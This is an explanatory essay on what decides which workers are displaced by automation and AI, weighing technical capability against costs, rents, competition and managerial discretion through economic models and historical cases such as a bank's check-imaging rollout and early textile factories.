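# Managerial choice and technical capability in deciding which workers are automated

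## What does it take for a worker to be replaced by a machine?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Economists usually analyze it by breaking production into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as reading the amount on a check, and a job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one person. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company deciding whether people, human-operated machines, software or industrial robots will handle its design, knitting, accounting and sales.

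Displacement is workers' loss of tasks or jobs to machines. It can happen long after the machine is invented. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to become comfortable with it, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. The occupation of elevator operator eventually disappeared. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only this one whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Nearly all the other machines that entered American workplaces in those sixty years took over some of an occupation's tasks and left people doing the rest.

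A list of what machines can do is a poor guide to who will lose a job, because someone has to buy the machine, rearrange the work around it and decide what happens to the staff, under whatever wages, laws and agreements apply. The question is how much displacement results from those decisions and conditions, and how much from the technology.

### From a capable machine to a smaller staff

Five steps lie between the two:

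1. A machine can do the task to the required standard.
2. Using it is cheaper than paying a person, or gives better results.
3. The firm adopts it, meaning that it actually uses the machine in production.
4. Managers redesign the work that remains.
5. Staffing adjusts, through dismissal, attrition (people leave and the firm does not replace them), retraining, or growth that absorbs the spare labor.

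*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) similarly treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, and a process can stall at any of them.

Technical capability, the first step, is the ability of a machine or program to do a task to the required standard, whatever the cost. It depends a little on where the task is done. For example, software that processes invoices is not much use to a firm that keeps them on paper. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares the same standardized tasks across countries and traces differences in what can be automated to factors such as digital records, formal procedures and trust.

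Researchers often summarize capability as exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. The most cited scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). They count a task as exposed if access to a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). A worker could therefore keep every exposed task and finish sooner. Telemarketers rank as the most exposed occupation in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023), which notes that language models might help telemarketers sell or might make the calls in their place, with the same score in both cases.

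A machine that can do a worker's job may still not be worth buying. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which a firm compares the unit costs of labor and capital for each task and picks the cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues add the expected cost of errors, compliance failures and damage to reputation, so an AI system with low running costs may still cost more than a worker.

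Adoption lags capability, but estimates of the gap vary. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reported a comparison by the AI company Anthropic, in which language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but 33% appeared in actual use of its chatbot, Claude. The second figure excludes other companies' products, so it probably understates use. Surveys of firms also vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey to put the share of US firms using AI at 18% around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. By October 2026, the Census figures ranged from 21% of firms with five to nine employees to 41% of those with 250 or more, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census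 Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, attributes much of the spread among such surveys to differences in sampling and weighting.

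Redesign is the step that outsiders most easily overlook. Exposure scores add up tasks as if automating one had no effect on the others. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that this is almost certainly wrong for most jobs, because the output depends on doing many different things right. And if software takes over two hours of everyone's day, managers still have to combine the remaining hours into fewer full jobs before anyone becomes unnecessary. That takes what *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as substantial investment in know-how, restructuring and new processes. Consistent with this, Bonney and colleagues find that employment declines are associated with deploying AI in whole business functions and investing in operations around it. Once they account for those, workers' use of AI for individual tasks is not associated with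 employment declines.

So far, few firms report having reached the last step. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. These are managers' own accounts, and a manager who never advertised a post may not count that as an effect on employment.

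### One office, four outcomes

A hypothetical office shows how much room the last few steps leave. It employs 100 clerks, and software can now do 40% of the hours they work. The work that took 100 clerks would take 60. The firm might:

- **Dismiss 40 clerks.** The office is down to 60 as soon as the notice periods end.
- **Stop hiring.** If 10% of the clerks leave each year, 90 remain after one year, 81 after two and 59 after five.
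- **Keep all 100 and produce more.** Each unit of output now takes 60% of the labor it used to, so 100 clerks have enough to do if output grows by two thirds (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67).
- **Not adopt the software.** The office stays at 100, with the old costs.

The capability is identical in all four cases. Dismissal and the hiring freeze end at the same headcount but harm different people. Under dismissal, 40 incumbent workers (people already employed when the firm automates) lose their jobs. Under the freeze no incumbent loses a job, but the office turns away the ten or so people it would otherwise have hired each year, around 50 over five years, most of whom will never know it. The freeze also costs the firm money, since it keeps paying clerks it does not need. If departures are spread evenly through the year, the firm pays roughly 90 clerk-years of surplus wages before the office gets down to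 60 clerks, less whatever it can recover by retraining people for other work.

When output grows, whether the software has replaced workers depends on why it grew. If the software let the firm cut its prices and the extra customers came only because of that, the clerks have lost 40% of their old tasks but no jobs, unless the customers came from a rival whose own clerks now have less to do. If output was going to grow by two thirds anyway, the firm would have needed about 167 clerks without the software, so it has avoided hiring 67 people even though its headcount has not changed.

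Recent reports suggest that companies respond to AI more by freezing hiring, or by growing without hiring, than by dismissing workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. In most cases the company planned to handle its growth with its existing staff, and in about a third it had left posts empty after resignations. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

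Using payroll records for several million US workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread job displacement across the economy. But by June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more dismissals, resignations or retirements. The economists do not claim to prove that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they control for education and some of the divergence predates generative AI.

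Capability still matters, because it determines how hard each path is in the clerks' office. If the software takes over 40% of the clerks' hours, output has to grow by two thirds to keep everyone busy. At 80% it has to grow fivefold, and at 98% fiftyfold. Growth on that scale has happened in weaving, where Bessen reports that machines took over 98% of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century while the number of weaving jobs rose. At 100%, no amount of growth keeps the clerks in that work, and the firm can only delay the job losses, find the clerks something else to do, or decline the software.

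### Prices, bargains and discretion

People who say that displacement is "a choice" often have quite different things in mind, and at least three of them need separating.

Prices and rules are the wages, taxes, software fees and laws that a firm faces. If clerks' wages rise or the software vendor halves its fee, an office that had no reason to automate may now have one. If the law makes dismissal slow and expensive, a hiring freeze becomes more attractive than layoffs. A firm that automates because wages are high is responding to a price, and most managers would do the same. Legislators influence some of those prices, through a payroll tax or a minimum wage for example, and in those cases the choice is theirs.

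Bargaining concerns what workers can make the firm agree to. A union might accept the software on condition that the office shrinks only by attrition. In some countries, a works council can press for the same thing. This is an elected body of employees with legal rights to be consulted on workplace decisions and sometimes to block them. Bargaining can also give an employer an extra reason to automate if it leads to high worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere.

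Managerial discretion is the range of choices managers can make that their firm would survive, given technology, prices and rules. Suppose two offices have the same software, wages and laws, and neither has a union. One dismisses 40 clerks and the other freezes hiring. If both are still in business ten years later, the difference between them is due to managerial discretion. But if the second office were in a market where rivals had already cut their prices, paying for 90 surplus clerk-years might bankrupt it, and in that case its managers never had the option of only freezing hiring. Discretion is therefore a matter of degree, and more profitable firms have more of it.

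A reported episode at Meta comes close to discretion in this sense. According to a summary in *The Pulse* of a Reuters investigation (Klaric, 2026), Meta's leadership decided to cut team sizes by 60% because of AI, and then the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his mind. The AI had presumably not become less capable between the two decisions. But Zuckerberg may have lowered his estimate of what it could do, in which case the reversal would partly reflect a better estimate of capability.

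The boundaries are not sharp, since a wage is a price to the manager who pays it but may also be the result of last year's bargain. It still helps to ask which party (a legislature, a union or an employer) would have to act differently to change the outcome.

### Holding the technology fixed

This suggests a test in which we hold the technology fixed, change the decider or the institution (the laws, taxes, contracts and worker representation under which a firm decides), and see whether displacement differs in amount, in timing or in who bears it. If the clerks' office would dismiss 40 people under one owner but decline the software under another, the amount differs. If a works council turns the dismissals into a five-year hiring freeze, the amount is unchanged, and a study that looked only at the final headcount would find no effect, though the effect on the clerks would be large. Manning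 and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 6.1 million American workers, 4.2% of the workforce in their sample, whose occupations are highly exposed to AI and who have little capacity to adapt if they lose their jobs. Clerical and administrative workers make up much of that group.

Real firms are harder to compare than hypothetical ones, because those that adopt a technology differ in other ways from those that don't, and were often already doing well. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms adopting AI grew by 10% in the two years after adoption, but this doesn't show that adoption created those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that AI use may be poorly measured, that firms may change their hiring in anticipation, and that the effects may spread to firms that never adopted AI. AI also improves so quickly that two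 firms adopting it a year apart are using quite different technology. The evidence is clearer for older machines that stayed much the same for years, in places where the owner or the law changed.

If every firm with a given machine sheds the same number of workers, there could be several reasons. The machine may leave nothing for those workers to do, competition may have left firms no other option, or managers with similar training and advisers may all have made the same choice, though others were possible.

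## When does it pay a firm to automate a task?

If a firm uses whichever is cheaper for each task, a person or a machine, its managers have almost nothing to decide. The cost of a person depends on the wage, and some jobs pay rent, meaning more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) conclude in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms tend to automate these jobs first, sometimes when a person would be cheaper for the economy as a whole. They estimate that the resulting losses cancelled most of the productivity that the US gained from automation between 1980 and 2016.

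### The cost rule

Start with the base wage, w, which workers of a given type earn in jobs that pay no rent. If a job does pay a rent, multiply w by μ, where μ = 1.2 means that the job pays 20% above the base wage. Dividing by ψ, the number of units of the task that the worker completes in an hour, gives the labor cost per unit. If the machine's cost per unit is m, the firm automates when

m < wμ/ψ

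A more productive worker is harder to replace, and a worker with a larger rent is easier to replace.

Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining, customs about pay, or an employer's decision to pay extra so that staff would lose more by being fired. Higher pay for scarce skills or for dangerous or unpleasant work does not count as a rent.

Suppose a task costs a firm $30 per unit in wages or $25 by machine, and the worker would produce an average of $22 of value in other jobs in the same time. The firm automates and saves $5, but the economy loses $3 because it spends $25 on a machine to free up labor worth $22. The worker's pay drops by $8, from $30 to $22. The firm gains $5 of that, and the other $3 is the economy's loss.

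The outcome depends on where the machine's cost falls:

| Machine's cost per unit | Does the firm automate? | Firm saves | Worker loses | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $21 | Yes | $9 | $8 | +$1 |
| $25 | Yes | $5 | $8 | −$3 |
| $32 | No | – | – | – |

In this example, automation is inefficient when the machine costs between $22 and $30. The firm and the economy both gain from automation if the machine costs less than $22, and the firm keeps the worker if it costs more than $30.

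Suppose the same $25 machine could also do a second task, for which the worker costs $22 and earns no rent. The firm would keep the worker on that task. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove a general version of this result. They assume that new machines are no more likely to suit high-rent tasks than low-rent ones, and that rents are unrelated to how productive the workers or machines are. The tasks that firms choose to automate still pay higher rents than the average task. They call the loss of these rents "rent dissipation".

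Getting rid of overpaid jobs makes an economy less efficient because there were already too few of them. An employer who has to pay $30 stops hiring once another worker would add less than $30 of value, while employers elsewhere, who pay $22, keep hiring until the last worker adds only $22. A worker who moves from the first kind of job to the second therefore adds less value. If the extra $8 had been compensation for danger, the firm would have made the same decision to automate, but it would have been a good one, because the machine would have spared someone the danger.

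Economists call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. This can happen without any rents. If a worker costs $30 and is worth $30 elsewhere, a $29 machine displaces that worker just as a $5 machine would, but the economy gains only $1 from the $29 machine. Rents also let a firm profit from machines that lower productivity, like the $25 machine in the example.

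### Estimates for the United States

Rents do not appear in any official statistics, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer them. They first estimated how many tasks each of 500 groups of American workers had lost to machines between 1980 and 2016, grouping workers by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. For each of 49 industries, they used data on industrial robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery to estimate how far automation had reduced labor's share of income. They then divided each industry's reduction among the groups according to who had held its routine jobs in 1980, assuming that firms automated only routine tasks.

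On this measure, workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, and people with postgraduate degrees lost few. A group's wages fell by roughly 20% relative to other groups' wages for every additional 10 percentage points of tasks it lost.

Comparing wage losses within each group shows how much of that fall was lost rent. In theory, the lowest-paid members earn no rents, so they lose only from the fall in the base wage, while better-paid members lose their rents as well. For every 10 points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16% between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th. At the 99th percentile, the fall was about the same as at the bottom, which fits the theory if machines still could not do some of the best-paid tasks. The extra loss above the 30th percentile implies that the lost jobs had paid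 about 37% more than the same workers could get elsewhere.

The second method tracks movement out of high-rent jobs, using four stand-ins for rent. Pay differences between industries and occupations imply rents of 39% in the lost jobs. Pay cuts after losing a job imply 20%. Two measures of how rarely people quit imply 28% and 45%, on the theory that few people leave a job that overpays them. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35%, which matches their estimate from the full model (standard error 12 points).

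In a model of the whole economy that uses these figures, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between the 500 groups. Of that, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for the affected workers and 10 from lost rents. Automation lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by 8%; without the loss of rents, the fall would have been 2.4%. Cost savings raised total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by 3.0%, but the loss of rents lowered it by 2.7%, offsetting 90% of the gain. If rents in the lost jobs were 20% instead of 35%, the offset would be about 60%, which is why the published range is 60% to 90%.

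The worked example shows why the offset is so large. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%, a figure for industrial robots that they apply to all automation. A machine therefore does a $30 task for $21, as in the top row of the table. The firm saves $9 and the worker loses $8, so the loss cancels 89% of the saving. With rents of 20%, the worker would be worth $25 elsewhere and would lose only $5, or 56% of the saving. With rents of 50%, the worker would lose $10, which is more than the firm saves. In that case, automation lowers US productivity by about 0.5% in the full model.

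The headline result depends heavily on the rent and the cost saving, but the main robustness checks vary only the rent. If machines typically cut costs by 50%, an $8 loss would cancel only about half of the saving. The evidence that automation destroyed unusually well-paid jobs is stronger than the evidence that it had almost no effect on productivity.

### Fixed wages and unseen motives

The theory assumes that the wage cannot fall to save the job. In the example, a wage of $24 would leave both sides better off than automation, because the worker's next job would pay $22 and the machine would cost the firm $25. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result disappears under efficient bargaining, in which employers and workers make every deal that benefits both. They argue that the result would still hold if wages adjusted only partially.

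These deals might fail because a single employer cannot rewrite a national union contract or a licensing rule, and because workers may not trust a firm that promises to hold off buying the machine if they take a pay cut. The data also offer some support for this view. If workers had generally kept their jobs at lower pay, we would not expect automation to move them out of high-rent jobs, yet the estimates based on such moves are similar in size to those based on wages. But those estimates range from about 20% to 45%, so pay could still have adjusted a good deal.

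Some rents also deter shirking. An employer who cannot watch staff closely may pay them extra so that they have something to lose if caught. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, the necessary premium depends on how much a shirker could earn on the side and how often the firm catches shirkers. If shirkers could earn an additional 36% of the base wage and the firm catches half of them, it has to pay 36% above the base wage. If it catches four out of five, 9% is enough. A firm in this position cannot offer $24 instead of $30, because its staff would start shirking. This makes it more plausible that wages stay fixed, but it also means that abolishing the premium would not be a workable way to prevent the inefficient automation.

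Part of what looks like rent may be compensation for hard or unpleasant work, and in that case automating the work wastes nothing. Adjusting for job quality with a 1977 survey lowers the wage-based estimate from 37% to 28%, but the survey is old and averaged over whole industries, so it probably misses a lot about job quality. The low quit rates are more convincing evidence of rent, since people have no special reason to keep a job whose extra pay only makes up for its hardships.

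The model may understate the harm because it assumes that everyone who loses a job immediately finds another, so the only cost is the lower value of the new job. If a worker is unemployed for six months, they produce nothing in that time, and the economy loses more than $3 per unit.

None of this evidence shows what any manager was trying to do. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, covered the paper for MIT News when it appeared in the May 2026 print issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The headline attributes a purpose to firms, and in the article Acemoglu goes further than the paper. He suggests that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits rose, depending on their "priorities and values", and says the type and extent of automation are "all a choice, 100 percent."

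In the model, however, competition leaves the manager no choice. It pushes prices down to the lowest available cost, so a firm that kept the $30 worker would lose its customers to a firm with the $25 machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo find more automation in industries with higher rents, but managers who knew nothing about rents and only looked for expensive tasks would produce the same pattern. Saving the job would require changing the wage, the price of the machine, or the rule or contract that keeps the wage up. Real managers often have profits to spare and could keep the worker anyway, but these data cannot show how many had that option.

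### When rival firms bear the cost

Displaced workers bear the losses from rent dissipation, and even a firm without competitors could cause these losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different loss, which falls on other firms and arises only under competition. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce spending. The firm that lays them off keeps all of the savings, but its rivals bear most of the fall in spending.

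The model has one industry with N identical firms. Each firm starts with one worker per task and decides what share of the tasks to give to AI. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so the cost of integrating AI rises with each additional task. Wages are fixed, and all firms choose once, at the same time, knowing exactly what will happen to demand.

With the paper's illustrative parameters, and the wage set at $100, the reasoning goes as follows:

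1. AI does a $100 task for $30, so automating it saves $70.
2. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and is still $70 short.
3. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.
4. With seven firms, the one that automated the task bears only $5 of that.

Before integration costs, automating a task is therefore worth $65 to the firm that does it but only $35 to the seven firms together. Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the lost sales per task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how steeply integration costs rise. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but a share of (s − ℓ)/k would maximize the firms' combined profits. With k at $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks when 35% would be best for the group.

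Automating 65% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so foresight does not help. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole $35. As the number of firms grows, the share each firm automates approaches 70%, where lost sales and integration costs cancel the entire gain in profit. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm expects to win customers by producing more, but they all expand together and none gains market share.

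The result depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, automation would increase demand, and competing firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but this assumption has only a small effect. If they spent half of their profits there, the paper's formula would give 61% instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that falling wages would narrow the gap without closing it.

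A more serious problem is how the model counts losses. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers prices rather than leaving goods unsold. Customers who keep their incomes benefit from the lower prices, but the paper's measure of welfare adds up only profits and wages in money terms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about more productive AI. The model gives a good reason to think that competing firms will automate more than is good for their joint profits, but a weaker reason to think that society as a whole is worse off.

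Managers also have more room to choose than the paper suggests when it says that "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back." In its seven-firm example, a firm that stopped automating at 35% while its rivals went to 65% would give up profit equal to 4.5% of its original wage bill, which a firm with wide margins could afford.

No one has yet tested the model on real firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. They accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this pattern to show up, and say their result describes a vulnerability, not what is happening now.

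### When colleagues become more expensive

Replacing one worker can also raise the cost of employing the others. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, start from the rent an employer pays to stop workers from shirking and ask which team member the employer should replace.

Three people work on a project, one after another. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays them only if it does. Each worker can see whether the previous one did their part, and shirks if the previous one shirked. The risk of setting off this chain helps keep everyone working. The manager has enough AI to do one of the jobs. The AI never shirks, costs as much as a person's effort, and does any of the three jobs equally well, so the jobs would have identical exposure scores.

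To see how the model works, suppose that effort costs each worker $10, and that success is certain if everyone works but half as likely for each person who shirks. The formulas of Cheng and colleagues then give the lowest pay that keeps everyone working:

| Job done by AI | First | Middle | Last | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.43 | $13.33 | $20.00 | $44.76 |
| First | $10 (AI) | $13.33 | $20.00 | $43.33 |
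| Middle | $20.00 | $10 (AI) | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| Last | $13.33 | $20.00 | $10 (AI) | $43.33 |

The last worker is the most expensive because there is no later worker who might shirk in response. Giving that job to the AI saves $10, but it raises the pay of the other two by $8.57. They know that the AI will do its part even if they do not, so shirking is less risky for them and the manager has to pay more to prevent it. Replacing the middle worker is worse than using no AI at all, because the first worker's shirking would no longer spread to the last.

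The manager can reduce the average cost slightly, to $42.66, by giving the AI the first job 45% of the time and the last job 55% of the time, without anyone being able to tell when. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is best not to replace anyone permanently, and that firms could do this by rotating AI across projects or shifts. However, in a variant where the AI can take over part of a job, the best plan is to give it the whole of the first or the last job.

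The worker with the largest rent is the most likely to be replaced, as Acemoglu and Restrepo would expect, but the worker with the smallest rent is almost as likely to be replaced, and the one in between is safe. Rents alone would not have predicted this pattern. Cheng and colleagues do not test the model on real teams, and many workplaces do not meet its conditions because people can often tell whether a colleague is a machine.

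The middle worker is also safe only because AI is scarce. Three AI agents would cost $30, less than any arrangement that includes a person, so a manager who could get all three would have no reason to keep any of the workers.

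## How much freedom do managers have in using a new technology?

Managers in real workplaces have more freedom than the models described so far allow, mostly over how to arrange the work that a machine leaves behind. In those models, firms decide what to automate by comparing costs, and a manager who decides otherwise puts the firm at a competitive disadvantage. At one large American bank, the same managers put the same technology into two departments and redesigned the jobs in opposite ways. In one department, they saved more labor by rearranging the jobs than by installing the machines. There is much weaker evidence that managers' own preferences determine whether a firm automates at all.

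### One bank, two floors

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied one of the 20 largest banks in the United States, which they call "Cabot Bank". Starting in 1998, they interviewed its workers and managers over 15 months, watched each department at work for about ten hours, and obtained the bank's figures on wages and productivity.

In 1994 the bank introduced check imaging. As each paper check passed through a sorting machine, a camera photographed both sides and software tried to read the amount. Clerks could then call up a check on a screen instead of looking for it in a box, and several could view it at once. Both departments used the system and reported to the same vice-president.

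The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before imaging, a proof machine operator took each bundle of checks through every stage. She removed the staples, typed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip, and hunted for the mistake if the two did not match. The software took over the typing for checks it could read, about 57% of them by 1999. For everything else, the managers followed a template from the equipment vendor, which split the operator's remaining tasks among three narrower jobs:

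| Task | Worker in 1988 | Worker in 1998 | Hourly pay in 1998 | Workers per million checks in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples, face checks the same way | Proof machine operator | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Type in legible amounts | Proof machine operator | Computer | – | – |
| Decipher and type in the other amounts | Proof machine operator | Keyer | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Balance the deposit | Proof machine operator | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

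Staffing fell from 67 workers per million checks to 53. The bank laid nobody off, because it was buying other banks and its daily volume rose from 1 million checks to 2.8 million. The department grew from 67 workers to 148. At the old rate it would have needed about 188, so the bank avoided about 40 hires.

Proof machine operators had earned $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. Most became image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague, and earned about 10% more. Check preparers earned 5% less than the operators had. The best keyers made $13.50 an hour, but the software was improving and the bank already needed fewer keyers per million checks.

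Upstairs, clerks handled the 3% of checks that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and large checks whose signatures had to be compared. Each clerk dealt with one type of problem. If a customer wrote a large check without the money to cover it and then ordered the bank to stop payment, three clerks might each search for the same check, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees.

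The vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their work, and the clerks generally agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account, so that one clerk would handle every problem with an account. The bank gave the clerks 80 hours of training and made the change before the imaging system was ready.

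Until then, 650 workers had processed 65,000 of these checks a day. By the end of 1995, the bank needed 530 workers to do this, still using paper. A year later, with imaging, it needed 470. Of the 180 positions that disappeared, 120 went in the reorganization and 60 after imaging arrived. Again there were no layoffs. About 30% of the staff, nearly 200 people, left every year, so the bank could shrink the department quickly by not replacing them.

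Hourly pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 after inflation, partly because the broader skills were valuable to rival banks. The increase may be somewhat overstated, because the later figure seems to cover the whole department in the journal article. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same three economists, gives both figures as averages for nonsupervisory workers. Some of the gains also went to different people. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost positions, while the new recruiting process favored college graduates.

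### What the bank's managers could decide

The contrast between the floors is weaker evidence of managerial discretion than it looks, because the work on the two floors was different. Removing staples does not help anyone balance a deposit, so once clerks could pass each other images instead of paper, there was little reason to keep those tasks in one job. Upstairs, a clerk who had just seen a stop-payment order knew to watch for a mistaken overdraft on the same account. Autor and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, using a theory by the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower in which employers combine tasks when doing one helps with another. A manager who did not care about making jobs more interesting might have made the same choices.

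Other banks provide a better comparison. According to a Cabot manager, some of them installed imaging but kept the narrow jobs in their equivalent of the upstairs department. Those banks had the same kind of work and technology, so the difference probably reflects a choice. But this is one manager's remark about competitors, with no staffing figures, so we can't tell from it how many jobs depended on the choice.

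The division of the savings into 120 and 60 also depends on the order of events. After the reorganization, one clerk looked for a check that three might have looked for before. Imaging would have eliminated much of that searching anyway, so if it had come first, it would probably have accounted for more of the savings. The managers also designed the new jobs with imaging in mind, and might not have reorganized without it.

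Cabot's managers had less freedom in other respects. Nobody at the bank seems to have considered paying people to type amounts that the software could read, since saving that labor was a main reason for buying the system. Regulations also kept some workers in their jobs. Federal Reserve rules required banks to return each paper check to the bank that had issued it, and state rules let customers demand their canceled checks, as two-thirds of Cabot's customers did. Cabot therefore still needed people to package paper checks that it had already photographed. Autor and colleagues expected many of these jobs to disappear if regulators accepted images instead, which would displace workers without any change in the machines or in the managers' preferences.

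A single case can show that a technology allows more than one set of jobs, but not how often managers have a real choice or whether the choice lasts. Autor and colleagues suspect that the market will reward the way Cabot designed jobs upstairs, but say too little time had passed to tell.

### Choosing technology for control

Cabot's managers wanted to process checks faster and more cheaply. Older scholarship, much of it Marxist, argues that owners also choose technology and ways of organizing work to gain control over workers.

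The economist Stephen Marglin made this argument about the first factories in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974). Before factories, British textile merchants used the putting-out system, in which they delivered wool or cotton to people's homes and paid for the finished yarn or cloth. Historians usually say that factories replaced this system because machines such as Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun cotton, needed more power than a cottage could supply.

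Marglin points out that factories also spread where they used the same machinery as cottages. Wool spinners used the spinning jenny, a machine that one person could work by hand, in both places. Some employers gathered weavers into sheds with the same kind of handloom they had at home. Benjamin Gott, a leading Yorkshire manufacturer, used no power in his spinning or weaving rooms for 25 years and apparently made a satisfactory profit.

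In Marglin's view, employers wanted factories so they could supervise workers. Weavers at home set their own hours, and when pay rose, many chose to work less. They could also keep some of the merchant's material. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth in a 40-hour week at home and 15 yards in a 60-hour week in a factory. The employer has 50% more cloth to sell, but the weaver produces no more per hour. Marglin agrees that supervision reduced employers' costs but denies that it made production more efficient, because the extra output came from extra work. A method can be cheaper for the employer without being cheaper for the economy, as with the $25 machine that replaces a $30 worker.

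He also argues that the factory shaped later technology. Inventors designed machines for factories because that was where they could sell them and where patent violations were easier to detect than in scattered cottages. After a few decades of this, factory machinery would be better than cottage machinery even if it had not been at the start.

The historian David Landes replied that employers may have wanted control, but that factories could not produce goods more cheaply than cottage workers until they had powered machines. Berg (1988) reviews the dispute in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* and finds both sides too simple.

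Marglin's own evidence gives Landes some support. He had no estimate of how common the handloom sheds were, and according to the history of cotton weaving he quotes, they were never the main form of organization. His notes show that in 1840 factories held 28% of the handlooms in the Coventry ribbon district and 19% of those in Norwich. Employers could evidently make money from supervision alone, but not enough to drive out home weaving. Berg adds that Marglin concentrates on the factory building and neglects machinery, which threatened workers' control of their work far more than a foreman did.

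But the machines alone did not make factories necessary, contrary to what Landes suggests. The water frame that Arkwright patented in 1769 was small and had a handle, and people could have used it at home. Berg quotes the historian R. L. Hills, who thinks Arkwright's partnership was afraid that cottagers would copy it. The partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of it as a small machine. If Hills is right, the most famous example of a machine that required a factory did so because of a business decision, made to protect the patent rather than to discipline spinners.

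Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), applied a similar argument to twentieth-century workplaces. He argued that employers use new technology to separate planning from doing, so that engineers and managers make the decisions and lower-paid workers follow instructions. One of his examples is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal parts by following a program. He saw no practical reason why a skilled machinist could not both write the program and run the machine. He argued that employers usually gave the programming to someone else so they could pay less for the rest of the work.

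In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble asks why numerically controlled machine tools prevailed. In the late 1940s, American engineers were working on two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from a drawing. This was meant to remove the need for the machinist's skill, which record-playback required for every new part. Industry largely abandoned record-playback, while the US Air Force paid to develop numerical control. Noble attributes this partly to military priorities and engineers' enthusiasm, and partly to managers who wanted to take control of production from machinists.

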